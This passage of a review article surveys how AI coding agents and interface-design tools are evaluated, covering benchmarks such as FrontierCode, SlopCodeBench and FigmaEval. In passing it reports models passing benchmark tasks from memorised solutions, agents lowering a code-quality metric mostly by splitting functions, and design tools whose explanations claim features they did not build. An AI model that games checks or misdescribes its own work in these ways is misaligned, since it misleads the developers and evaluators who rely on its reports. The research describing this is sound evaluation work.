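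OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Passing this way is weak evidence that the model can work out what a user wants.

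OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken. Some tests were too strict, and others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch could pass. Human reviewers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in a review led by AI agents. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent, so if only about 70 percent of the tasks are sound, they must have passed some of the broken ones.

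### Conditions that a patch must meet

One remedy is to write down what a maintainer would insist on and grade every patch against it. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark FrontierCode on this idea. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers created from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, so an agent has to infer much of what the maintainer wants from the code and the project's guidelines.

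Each task has a rubric, and some of its criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would refuse to compromise on. The rule for scoring is

Score = 0, if the patch fails any blocker

Score = weighted share of all criteria that the patch meets, otherwise

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight and a patch meets nine. An ordinary average gives it 90 percent. Under this rule, it still gets 90 percent if the missed criterion is about readability, but it gets zero if that criterion is a blocker. The clinic memo that never settled the lease question would also score zero if settling that question were a blocker.

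The criteria cover the scope of a patch as well as the program's behavior. Scope checks limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change, and a language model sometimes checks that the changes stay within one part of a file. These checks penalize an agent that fixes a bug but also rewrites an unrelated module, which gives the maintainer more code to review and more that could go wrong.

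FrontierCode also grades the tests that the agent writes. The grader runs them on the original code, where they should fail. A test that passes there can't detect the bug if it comes back. This check catches empty tests with little effort, but weak tests can still pass it. If the task is to add a new function, any test that calls the function will fail on the original code because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test doesn't check the result.

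To avoid failing valid patches, the benchmark can use a language model to adapt its tests to the names and error messages in the agent's code. This should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`, but the model could also introduce mistakes into the tests.

Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch, then writes a valid alternative solution to see whether the rubric wrongly fails it. Lu and colleagues report an 81 percent improvement over earlier benchmarks, but they define it inconsistently, in one place as the reduction in false positives (bad patches that pass) compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as the reduction in all grading errors compared with several benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which makes the claim hard for outsiders to check.

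### Two patches with the same output

Lu and colleagues give an example of a problem that a blocker can detect and a test of behavior can't. The task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project whose code prints warnings in many places. The maintainer asks for a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to handle them all. It should add the prefix "warning:" and always print to standard error, the channel that programs use for messages about problems. The agent has to find every warning in the code and make it use the new function.

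Some warnings run over several lines. In simplified form, the maintainer wants this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place, and a test that checks only the output gives the same result for both. But the request was meant to let the maintainer control all warnings from one function. If the maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a file, the first version sends the whole message there. The second sends only the first line to the file and still prints the rest on the screen, so the maintainer has to search the code for the stray lines, a search the new function was supposed to make unnecessary.

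The maintainer made this a blocker, so the second patch scores zero. That seems harsh, since the program works, the fix would take minutes, and a patch that did nothing would get the same score. A maintainer would probably ask for the change and then merge the patch, but FrontierCode, like METR's study, allows no second attempt. The zero is easier to defend if the score measures only whether the maintainer could merge the patch as it stands.

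The example also shows why style and intent are hard to separate. The fault is visible in two neighboring lines, and a reviewer using METR's form might well have called it a code quality problem. But the project's formatting rules alone wouldn't reveal the fault to someone who didn't know why the maintainer wanted the function. Some of the quality complaints in METR's study may have been of this kind, including complaints about code that would become hard to extend, so they can't all be dismissed as matters of taste.

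### Scores from June to October 2026

When Cognition introduced FrontierCode in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 percent on version 1.1. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, uses the hardest 100 tasks as its main measure for that version. If the October figure is for the same 100 tasks, the best score rose by about 20 points in under five months. The comparison is rough because the benchmark changed between versions. For example, version 1.1 gives zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use, such as looking up a solution.

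Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark on October 27. Its reference solutions change 67 percent more files and 89 percent more lines than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43 percent more blockers. Many of the new criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both.

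| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The best and worst of these models are 11 points apart on version 1.1 and 28 points apart on version 2.0. SWE-2 drops from third place to sixth. The larger tasks and stricter criteria may reveal differences in ability that the earlier version didn't show. Some developers may also have tuned their models to tasks like those in the earlier version. The scores alone can't show how much each explanation contributes.

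The score of 45.5 percent is an average of the points patches earned, not the share of patches that maintainers could merge. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, and one that passes can still lose points for lesser faults, so the share that passes is normally higher than the score. If the passing patches earned 80 percent of the available points on average, a score of 45.5 percent would mean that about 57 percent of patches had passed.

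It is also unclear how well a human developer would score on FrontierCode. In 80 percent of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch that the project originally merged, in some cases because Cognition had found subtle errors in that patch during its reviews. In an automated audit, Cognition also found a security vulnerability in one project's own solution. Some of the original human patches might therefore fail the blockers. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches they saw. FrontierCode has no similar baseline, so the gap between the best model's 45.5 percent and a perfect score doesn't show how far the model is from a competent contributor.

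## Programs extended over several rounds of requirements

The difference between the two versions of the jsonschema logging patch would have mattered only later, when the maintainer wanted to send warnings somewhere else. Much of a program's design also matters only when the program has to change. A developer decides how to divide the work into functions and files and which parts depend on which. Those decisions determine how much code someone must read, change and recheck to add the next feature.

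Two programs that behave the same way get the same test results even if their designs differ, and adding more tests of current behavior won't reveal the difference. Maintainers who reject a patch that passes its tests are partly predicting how difficult later changes will be. Evaluators can check that prediction by changing the requirements and seeing how hard the program is to adapt.

### A search tool built in five stages

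*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, released March 2026, revised May) is a benchmark in which the requirements change repeatedly. It has 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, an agent receives a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it receives new requirements and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation. The agent never sees the tests. The specification describes only what a user of the program can observe, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints, so the agent has to choose the internal design itself.

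One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for an exact text or a regular expression (a formula for a text pattern), and print the location of every match.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Accept patterns with placeholders that stand for pieces of code. The pattern `$X == $X`, for instance, should find any comparison of something with itself.
4. Select pieces of code by type, and apply automatic fixes.
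5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent can pass the first checkpoint with a single loop that opens every `.py` file and searches its text. If it writes the file ending and the search method directly into that loop, it has to rework the loop at the second checkpoint and again at the third, where the program must also analyze the code's grammar. An agent that starts with separate parts for recognizing languages and matching rules can extend each part instead. Both programs pass the first checkpoint's tests. In one solution that Orlanski and colleagues reproduce, the agent kept adding to the same function, which by the fifth checkpoint had 117 lines and handled every kind of rule inside one loop.

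### Scores on the 196 checkpoints

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and counted solved checkpoints in three ways. The strict score requires a program to pass every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests. The core score counts only tests of behavior that the specification states or shows in an example. No agent solved every checkpoint of any problem. GPT 5.5 had the best strict score, solving 29 checkpoints (14.8 percent). Claude Opus 4.6 has the best core score in the results table, but the text says it was Opus 4.5.

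Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, had added newer models by late November.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% |

The best strict score has risen by only three checkpoints since May, to 32, but strict scoring is harsh. One failed test fails the checkpoint and every later one until the agent repairs the fault. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) measures the share of tests that each finished program passed, and describes pass rates on this benchmark as close to saturation. The specifications also leave some edge cases for the agent to infer, so a failure may come from a wrong guess rather than poor design.

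A similar benchmark supports this reading. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, took 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 real projects. They had three families of models check each specification against its hidden tests, and rewrote it until all three accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5's final program passed every test in 67 percent of the chains, and the ten agents in the study averaged 51 percent. These agents started from existing projects rather than an empty folder, so the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Still, it would be wrong to conclude from the SlopCodeBench scores that agents can't extend their own code.

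The share of checkpoints that passed the core tests dropped from 65 percent at the start of a problem to 36 percent at the end. Bad design may have caused the decline, but the later requirements may also be harder. To separate the two explanations, Orlanski and colleagues would have had to give agents the same late checkpoint with well-designed code to build on.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their first measure, structural erosion, uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. Each `if` or loop adds a path, so the number is roughly one more than the count of such decisions. Every function gets a mass:

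mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10:

Erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has three functions.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| C | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |

Only A exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 200/250 = 0.8. The square root keeps long but simple functions from dominating the result.

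Their second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

Verbosity = (lines that a rule flags or that duplicate other code) / (all lines)

The researchers wrote 137 rules for wasteful patterns, such as rebuilding a list one item at a time when a built-in operation would do. Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are flagged by these rules or duplicated. If a 200-line program has 40 flagged lines and 30 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 60/200 = 0.3.

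Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77 percent of runs, and verbosity in 75.5 percent. On a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had dropped the library and written two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, so changing how the program reads options would require editing all fourteen branches.

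For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python repositories that people maintain. Agent code averaged 0.68 on erosion and 0.44 on verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for human code. Human repositories with fewer than 100 GitHub stars had about the same averages as the rest, so the popularity of some projects doesn't explain the gap. Erosion also grew about five times as fast in agent code, by 0.026 per checkpoint versus 0.005 per sampled commit (a saved change) in the human projects.

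The comparison of growth rates is much weaker than the comparison of averages. A checkpoint adds a set of features to a small, new program, while a commit may change only a few lines of a very large one. One overgrown function can greatly change a small program's erosion score but barely affect a large program's. A fairer test would have people build the same 36 programs from the same specifications.

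Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. On the leaderboard, GPT 6 Astra's verbosity is 0.16, half of GPT 5.5's, but its erosion is slightly higher (0.56 against 0.49). Claude Opus 5.5's erosion is 0.70 at medium reasoning effort and 0.50 at a higher setting, which costs about four times as much per checkpoint.

### Asking for better code

In the main runs, Orlanski and colleagues told agents only to implement the specification. They also tried an "anti-slop" prompt that listed habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, needless checks and heavy nesting.

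| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, anti-slop | Strict score, plain prompt | Strict score, anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The agents wrote cleaner code from the start, but it generally still got worse with each checkpoint. A second prompt, which asked for a plan before any code, had a similar but smaller effect. Across the prompts, quality fell by 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average, and the researchers conclude that prompting improves the initial quality but doesn't change how fast it declines. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt wrote code that improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

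GPT 5.5 also solved 11 fewer checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt. Some of that drop may be chance, because a single early mistake can make an agent fail several checkpoints, and GPT 5.3 Codex solved no fewer with the prompt. But *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) reports a larger drop when a program's structure is prescribed in detail. The researchers had agents build the server side of web applications in 80 tasks and add features in another 20, across eight web frameworks. They kept the required outward behavior fixed while adding rules about the architecture, the database and how the code should access it. The more capable agents' pass rates on tests of behavior fell by an average of 30 points from the loosest to the strictest versions.

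*Constraint decay* doesn't measure how well programs hold up as requirements are added, because the agents received all these rules at the outset. Using a database also creates new ways to fail, and faults in handling data were the leading cause of errors, so the drop reflects the difficulty of both following a design and handling the extra components. Even so, an agent that passes behavioral tests when it can choose any structure may fail them when its code has to fit an existing project.

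### Whether erosion predicts trouble

The benchmark's data provide little evidence that erosion makes the next change harder, the reason erosion should matter. The correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018, which is practically zero. Erosion's correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint was 0.167. The number of lines in the program was a better predictor of both, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Differences in difficulty between problems may hide some effect of erosion.

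Chapados and colleagues provide a stronger test because they lowered erosion deliberately. After each turn in which an agent changed code, their software listed any changed function with a complexity above 6 and asked the agent to simplify it. A comparison group received the same general instructions without the measurements. On 35 SlopCodeBench problems, GPT-6 Luna's erosion averaged 0.70 in the comparison group. With the measurements, it averaged almost zero, and the other three models also ended near zero.

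The programs didn't become more correct. When the agents received the complexity reports along with reports on untested lines, the share of hidden tests they passed fell by 0 to 5.8 points, depending on the model. None of these differences was statistically significant, though a further analysis of the pooled results suggested a small loss.

The formula helps explain how erosion could fall so far. In the three-function example, an agent could split function A into four functions, each with a complexity of 6 or less. Erosion would drop from 0.8 to 0, even though the program still made the same decisions. To see how much of this had happened, Chapados and colleagues merged functions used only once back into the code that called them. For three of the four models, only 8 to 18 percent of the difference in erosion remained. The agents did simplify the code somewhat, since the total number of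 branches fell by 14 to 21 percent for those models, but most of the improvement seems to have come from moving code into new functions.

Splitting a function can be worthwhile if each piece has a clear job and someone can change it without reading the others. The erosion score is the same whether the split achieves this or only spreads one tangled procedure across four functions. The score also doesn't reflect future requirements. A search tool with three languages hard-coded in its main loop is adequate if nobody ever needs a fourth. So erosion is better understood as another surface measure than as a measure of whether a program serves its purpose. It can help a reviewer find code worth reading, but it becomes much less informative once an agent is trying to lower it.

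Chapados and colleagues still expect simpler code to help in larger programs and over longer series of changes. That is plausible, and they propose a new benchmark to test it.

### The same task on human and agent code

A more direct way to judge a design is to have someone build on it. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks. For each task, they deleted the contents of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them from a description. This produced two versions of the project, one with the original human code and one with the agent's, and both passed the existing tests. The same model then tried to resolve the benchmark's original issue on each version. Because the follow-up task and the model stayed the same, any consistent difference in the results should come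 from the code.

The short version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, reports that agent code "consistently" leads to more failures, with success rates 1 to 13 points lower. But in the full results, which cover four models and four benchmarks, the success rate was lower on agent code in 12 of 16 comparisons, higher in three and equal in one. Some of the samples were very small. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on one benchmark was a difference of two tasks out of 16.

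The combined results are more convincing. In 454 cases, models succeeded on only one of the two versions, and in 64 percent of those it was the human code. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a split, even allowing for the same tasks recurring across models.

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that distinguished the cases where only the human code led to success. Changes in how the agent's code checked its inputs or handled errors raised the odds of such a case by a factor of 1.83. For example, the human version of a function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version quietly returns an empty result. Both versions pass the existing tests, which don't cover that situation, but later code may depend on the error. These changes were far from the whole explanation, since a model judge connected the failing test to the change in only about a fifth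 of the cases it examined. Cyclomatic complexity and three other standard measures of the earlier code made no detectable difference.

The experiment may exaggerate how hard agent code is to extend. Developers wrote the follow-up tests for the human version, so a test could fail because the agent had made a different but reasonable choice about something nobody had specified. Models may also have memorized the published fixes for some of these tasks, as OpenAI found for SWE-bench Verified, and a memorized fix would fit the human code better than the agent's.

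Newer models also show a smaller gap. In one experiment, Cuadron and Gupta gave models the same request on human code and on agent code that had passed all its hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 96.5 percent of the time on the human code and 95.9 percent on the agent code, and no model's gap exceeded 4 points. Undetected mistakes did much more damage. A request that followed an undetected failure was about twice as likely to fail as one that started from working code, and agents later repaired only 14 to 33 percent of the failing tests. When the researchers told agents that a request had failed and allowed one repair, the average share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 percent.

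In these experiments, an agent's unnoticed errors and small changes in behavior hindered later work more than the structure of its functions did. Better tests could catch many of them, but only if someone thinks to test the behavior that a later change will need.

### What reverted changes can show

Evidence from a real company looks more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a business software firm whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests per active developer, merged or unmerged, rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly.

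A revert is good evidence that something went wrong. Developers typically revert a change when it causes a noticeable problem, they can trace the problem to it, and they can remove it without disturbing later work. A sudden wave of badly broken code would probably have raised the share of reverted changes, so the study gives some evidence against one.

Poor design rarely leads to a revert. Nobody would revert the jsonschema patch that left stray warnings behind, because the program works. A developer would find the stray lines months later, spend an afternoon moving them, and record the work as an ordinary change. A bad design also becomes harder to revert as people build more code on it, so the mistakes that take the most work to fix may be among the least likely to be counted. Rapid growth in the number of changes also lowers the share of reverts, because reverts of last month's changes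 are divided by this month's larger total.

A revert also requires someone to notice the problem. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while automated review expanded. He and colleagues therefore say that reverts don't capture defects, incidents or maintainability, and that they can't rule out a decline in quality.

Revert counts from public projects have similar limits. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 90-day revert rates of 6.1 percent for OpenAI's Codex, 11.5 percent for people and 14.5 percent for Devin. Kraishan found reverts by searching the commit messages for later changes to the file that each pull request edited most. This method misses cases where a developer rewrites the code without calling it a revert, and it may count reverts of other changes to the same file. People also give different agents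 different work, so the ranking may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that addresses maintainability more directly. Developers extended code that others had written with an AI assistant's help, and the researchers found no evidence that this help made the code harder to maintain. But people helped write that code, so the result may not apply to programs that agents build and extend alone.

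## Interface designs judged by resemblance, polish and use

People use a program through its interface, the screens and controls that show them information and let them tell the program what to do. An interface for booking a restaurant table serves its purpose if a first-time user can book one with it. Researchers have evaluated AI-generated interfaces by comparing the screens with existing ones, asking designers which of two they prefer, or scoring them against written criteria. They have seldom watched anyone try to use the interfaces.

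### Resemblance to an existing page

The older approach gives a model a picture of a page and measures how closely the model reproduces it. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Design2Code*, collected 484 real web pages, gave models a screenshot of each, and asked for code that would display the same page. A program then compared a screenshot of the result with the original. It found the blocks of text in both, paired blocks with similar wording, and computed four scores:

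- Block match is the area of the paired blocks divided by the area of all blocks, counting both screenshots. Missing blocks and invented ones both lower it.
- The text score is the share of characters that paired blocks have in common.
- The position score of a pair is 1 − max(h, v). Here h is the horizontal distance between the centers of the two blocks, as a fraction of the page's width, and v is the vertical distance, as a fraction of its height.
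- The color score reflects how similar the text colors in each pair would look to a person.

A fifth score compares the two screenshots as whole images. The program paints over the text, uses a model called CLIP to turn each screenshot into a vector, and measures how similar the two vectors are.

Suppose a bakery's page has its opening hours in the left half and its address in the right, with centers at 0.25 and 0.75 of the width. A generated page uses the same words and colors but swaps the two blocks. Each block has moved by half the page's width, so the position score is 0.5, while the other three block scores stay at 1. If the new page also has an extra line about public holidays, a tenth as large as the original text, block match falls to 200/210, or about 0.95. Customers might well prefer this page, but the scores measure only how closely it matches the original.

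Resemblance is a sensible measure for the task in *Design2Code*, because someone who wants a finished design turned into code wants a copy. But people didn't always prefer a close copy. Si and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 pages by GPT-4V next to the originals. The workers judged 49 percent of them similar enough to replace the original, yet considered the model's page better designed in 64 percent of cases. At least 15 of the 100 pages were therefore judged better designed than the original but too different to replace it. The workers didn't carry out tasks on the pages, so this doesn't show that visitors would find the new pages easier to use.

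Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *CANVAS*, extended the approach to Figma, software in which designers draw and arrange screens before anyone programs them. In 298 tasks a model had to copy a mobile screen, and in 300 it had to make a specified change to one. Four scores measured how close the result came to the reference:

- Structural similarity compares patterns of light and dark in small areas of the two images.
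- Attention similarity compares where a program trained on eye-tracking data expects people to look.
- Caption similarity compares the descriptions that an image-reading model writes of the two screens.
- Component similarity pairs up buttons, text and shapes, and compares their positions, wording and colors.

These scores can move in opposite directions. GPT-4o's edits raised component similarity to the target by 0.015 on average but slightly lowered attention and caption similarity. Jeong and colleagues give the example of an extra line break, which barely alters a label's text but can greatly change the program's prediction of where people will look.

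The researchers also had design experts compare pairs of copies, and used the four scores to predict the experts' choices. The predictions were right 75 percent of the time on pairs held back for testing, although structural similarity made no detectable contribution (p = 0.82). The experts were judging similarity to a reference, so this result supports using the scores to measure copying. It doesn't show that the scores can be used to identify a good design made from scratch. A brief that states only what a screen has to do allows many good designs besides the reference.

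### Designers' choices without a reference

In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) had ten AI tools build websites and small web applications from 30 written client briefs. They relied on expert designers, without references, instead of automatic scores because visual quality has no single correct answer and earlier studies had found that common image scores can contradict people's preferences, especially for design-heavy images. They also argued that numerical ratings are unreliable because designers interpret the scale differently, and that open online votes are flawed because people follow the crowd. In one experiment they cite, a single early upvote raised a post's final score by about 25 percent.

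In one study, 194 professionals compared pairs of sites built from the same brief, without knowing which tools had made them. They had to view each page in full before answering one question: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" Over 4,075 comparisons, the tools' win rates ranged from 38.9 percent for Replit to 67.5 percent for Orchids.

That question covers the whole site and the client's purpose, which neither *Design2Code* nor *CANVAS* does. But Jung and colleagues say that their benchmark measures only visual craft, not loading time, accessibility or code quality. If nobody tests the booking form, a professional could choose an attractive site whose form loses the customer's details.

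### Promises kept and needs missed

Many of these tools also explain their designs as they work, describing, for example, a planned three-column grid or tabs that people can operate from the keyboard. Someone without design training may take such an explanation as evidence that the design is sound. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the interfaces match these explanations. The title is the paper's term for convincing design talk that has little relation to what the tool built.

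They wrote 24 tasks, with eight on organizing information, eight on visual style and eight on functional matters such as a restaurant reservation in several steps. Five tools attempted every task, which produced 120 interfaces. The researchers then listed each design reason that a tool had stated concretely enough to check. Two evaluators decided independently whether the interface implemented it fully, partially or not at all. The fidelity score is

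Fidelity = (N_full + 0.5 · N_partial) / N_total

A second score measures whether the interface meets needs that the task implies but doesn't state. The researchers built two established design principles into each task through its description of the users and their situation. For functional tasks, the principles included showing people what the system is doing, letting them undo a step, and preventing errors. Each principle counts as 1 if the interface implements it and 0 otherwise, and the principle score is the average of the two.

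| Tool | Fidelity, all tasks | Fidelity, functional tasks | Principles, all tasks | Principles, functional tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Bolt | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| ChatGPT | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Vercel v0 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Firebase Studio | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Average fidelity was 0.75 on all tasks and 0.66 on functional ones. Imteyaz and colleagues therefore report that about 25 percent of the stated reasons were not implemented, and 34 percent for functional requirements. Because partial work earns half credit, these percentages measure the share of credit lost. For example, a tool that states eight reasons and implements five fully, two partially and one not at all has a fidelity of 6/8, or 0.75. One of its eight reasons is missing, and three are not fully implemented.

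The sharpest mismatch in the results is Claude's on functional tasks. It earned 85 percent of the available credit for doing what it had said, but its principle score of 0.06 over eight tasks means it implemented only one of 16 principles. Its explanations were fairly accurate, but the interfaces they described lacked most of what the tasks called for. For example, a tool's explanation of a reservation page might list a calendar, a set of times and a confirmation button. If the page includes all three, its fidelity is 1. But if a customer who picks the wrong day has to start again, and nothing on the page shows whether the booking went through, the page fails on both principles. Checking it only against the tool's explanation would not reveal either failure.

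The functional principle scores may exaggerate the problem. They give no partial credit, and the tasks banned ready-made component libraries, which makes interactive features more work to build. The evaluators agreed closely on whether an interface implemented a principle (κ = 0.90), so careless rating is unlikely to explain the scores, but they may all have been strict. A tool can score well on fidelity by making only a few easy promises and keeping them. The tools ran on 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each tool attempted each task only once.

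Newer models do very well when someone has written the requirements down. In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) had 15 recent models design screens for 160 briefs and checked each design against a list of criteria, such as the requested content, controls for the necessary actions, and totals that add up. Every model met more than 90 percent of the criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 met 99.2 percent, slightly more than the human designers' 98.0 percent.

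The models' designs changed much less with the brief than the human designs did. The briefs came in pairs that asked for the same kind of screen in different industries. On a scale where higher numbers mean less alike, pairs of designs by the same model averaged 0.58 and the human pairs averaged 0.90. A settings page for a clinic can reasonably look like one for a gym, so similarity within a pair isn't necessarily a fault. The human designers had also adapted examples from online galleries, which probably added variety unrelated to the brief. Their paired designs differed more than a model's designs for two unrelated tasks, which averaged 0.81. Still, a model can score almost perfectly on the checklist by putting the right content into a familiar layout, and the checklist doesn't test whether the layout suits its users.

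### A rubric for the whole set of screens

The best evidence that automatic scoring can work for interfaces comes from *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark that measures how well the pieces are arranged as well as whether they are present. It turns 84 public Figma designs into briefs that call for 783 screens in total, about nine per task. Each brief lists the screens, their content and how they connect, and comes with colors, fonts, basic components and images, but leaves out the original layout. For Foodgo, a burger-ordering app, one group of screens must show the burger, its price, a way to change the portion and a spice level from mild to hot, and the agent decides how to arrange them.

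Eleven models produced designs in Figma. Three model judges scored each design three times on 22 criteria worth 53 points. Each judge looked through all the screens before scoring them as a set. Some criteria require comparing screens, such as whether a price stays the same from the product page to the payment page. Others cover grouping, spacing, color and the order of information. Developers can also use rubrics like this one to train models.

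Professional designers separately compared pairs of designs for the same brief and picked the better deliverable, without seeing the models' names or the automatic scores. The model judges scored the chosen design higher in 76.58 percent of these comparisons.

The two rankings of the eleven models were also close, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.764. In the published scores, the rubric and the designers put 48 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order and six in the opposite order, and the designers had one tie. The correlation understates the agreement that matters, because all the disagreements were among five models in the middle. The designers had hardly any preference between those five, whose win rates with designers were between 46.8 and 49.5 percent. The rankings of the top four and bottom two models were identical.

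Huang and colleagues also tested how much the detailed criteria helped. When the same judges gave each design one overall score, they agreed with the designers 65.6 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 71.2 percent when they gave six scores for broad qualities such as layout and consistency. Goyal and colleagues had similarly found that people agreed much better on specific errors in book summaries than on an overall rating. In the Figma study, though, the judges saw the complete set of screens every time and only the questions changed. This suggests that evaluators can judge a work as a whole without giving it a single overall mark, and that several precise questions about the whole may work better.

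This is the strongest counterevidence on interfaces, since a rubric that covered the whole deliverable did track experts' judgments. But Huang and colleagues don't report how many designers took part, how many votes they cast or how often two designers agreed, so it is unclear how precise the 76.58 percent is or how much room there is for improvement. The rubric also drew on faults that professional designers had noticed in AI-generated Figma files, so it may work less well on human designs or on designs from future models that make different mistakes.

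The overall score can still hide a serious fault, as the average did for the clinic memo. Consistent information is worth three points, and a design gets none if a core contradiction would lead someone to a wrong action. A design with the wrong total on a payment screen but no other faults could still score 50 out of 53, or 94 percent. A separate check gives zero to designs that have broken down completely, such as those with mostly unreadable screens, but one wrong total would not trigger it.

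### Good components on a confusing screen

The models' scores followed a similar pattern for applications in every industry. The differences between models were larger when Huang and colleagues compared types of screen. The models differed less on onboarding screens, which greet new users and usually have one message and one main button. They differed most on product pages, transactions and dashboards, where a designer has to fit many pieces of information around a decision the user needs to make.

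Huang and colleagues explain this by the way design choices affect one another. Making one element stand out makes its neighbors less noticeable, so "individually reasonable components can still form a confusing interface". On a Foodgo product page, a large photograph of the burger, a bold price and a bright order button each make sense. Together they might draw attention away from the spice level, and customers would order without noticing that it was set to hot. A reviewer who looked at each component alone would miss this problem.

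Two real examples from the benchmark are simpler. GPT-6 Astra designed a set of customer testimonials with two arrow buttons for moving between them, and both arrows point right. Each arrow looks fine on its own, but a visitor can't tell which one goes back. The same model made a rewards card that shows progress of four out of eight above eight identical cup icons, so the icons don't show which four the customer has earned.

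The explanation fits these examples, but the gaps between models don't prove it. A dashboard also contains more text, numbers and controls than an onboarding screen, so a weaker model has more chances to make ordinary mistakes such as overlapping labels. Text matching on the judges' comments found overlapping elements in 55 percent of runs and inconsistent data or logic in 68 percent. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare crowded screens whose components all passed inspection on their own.

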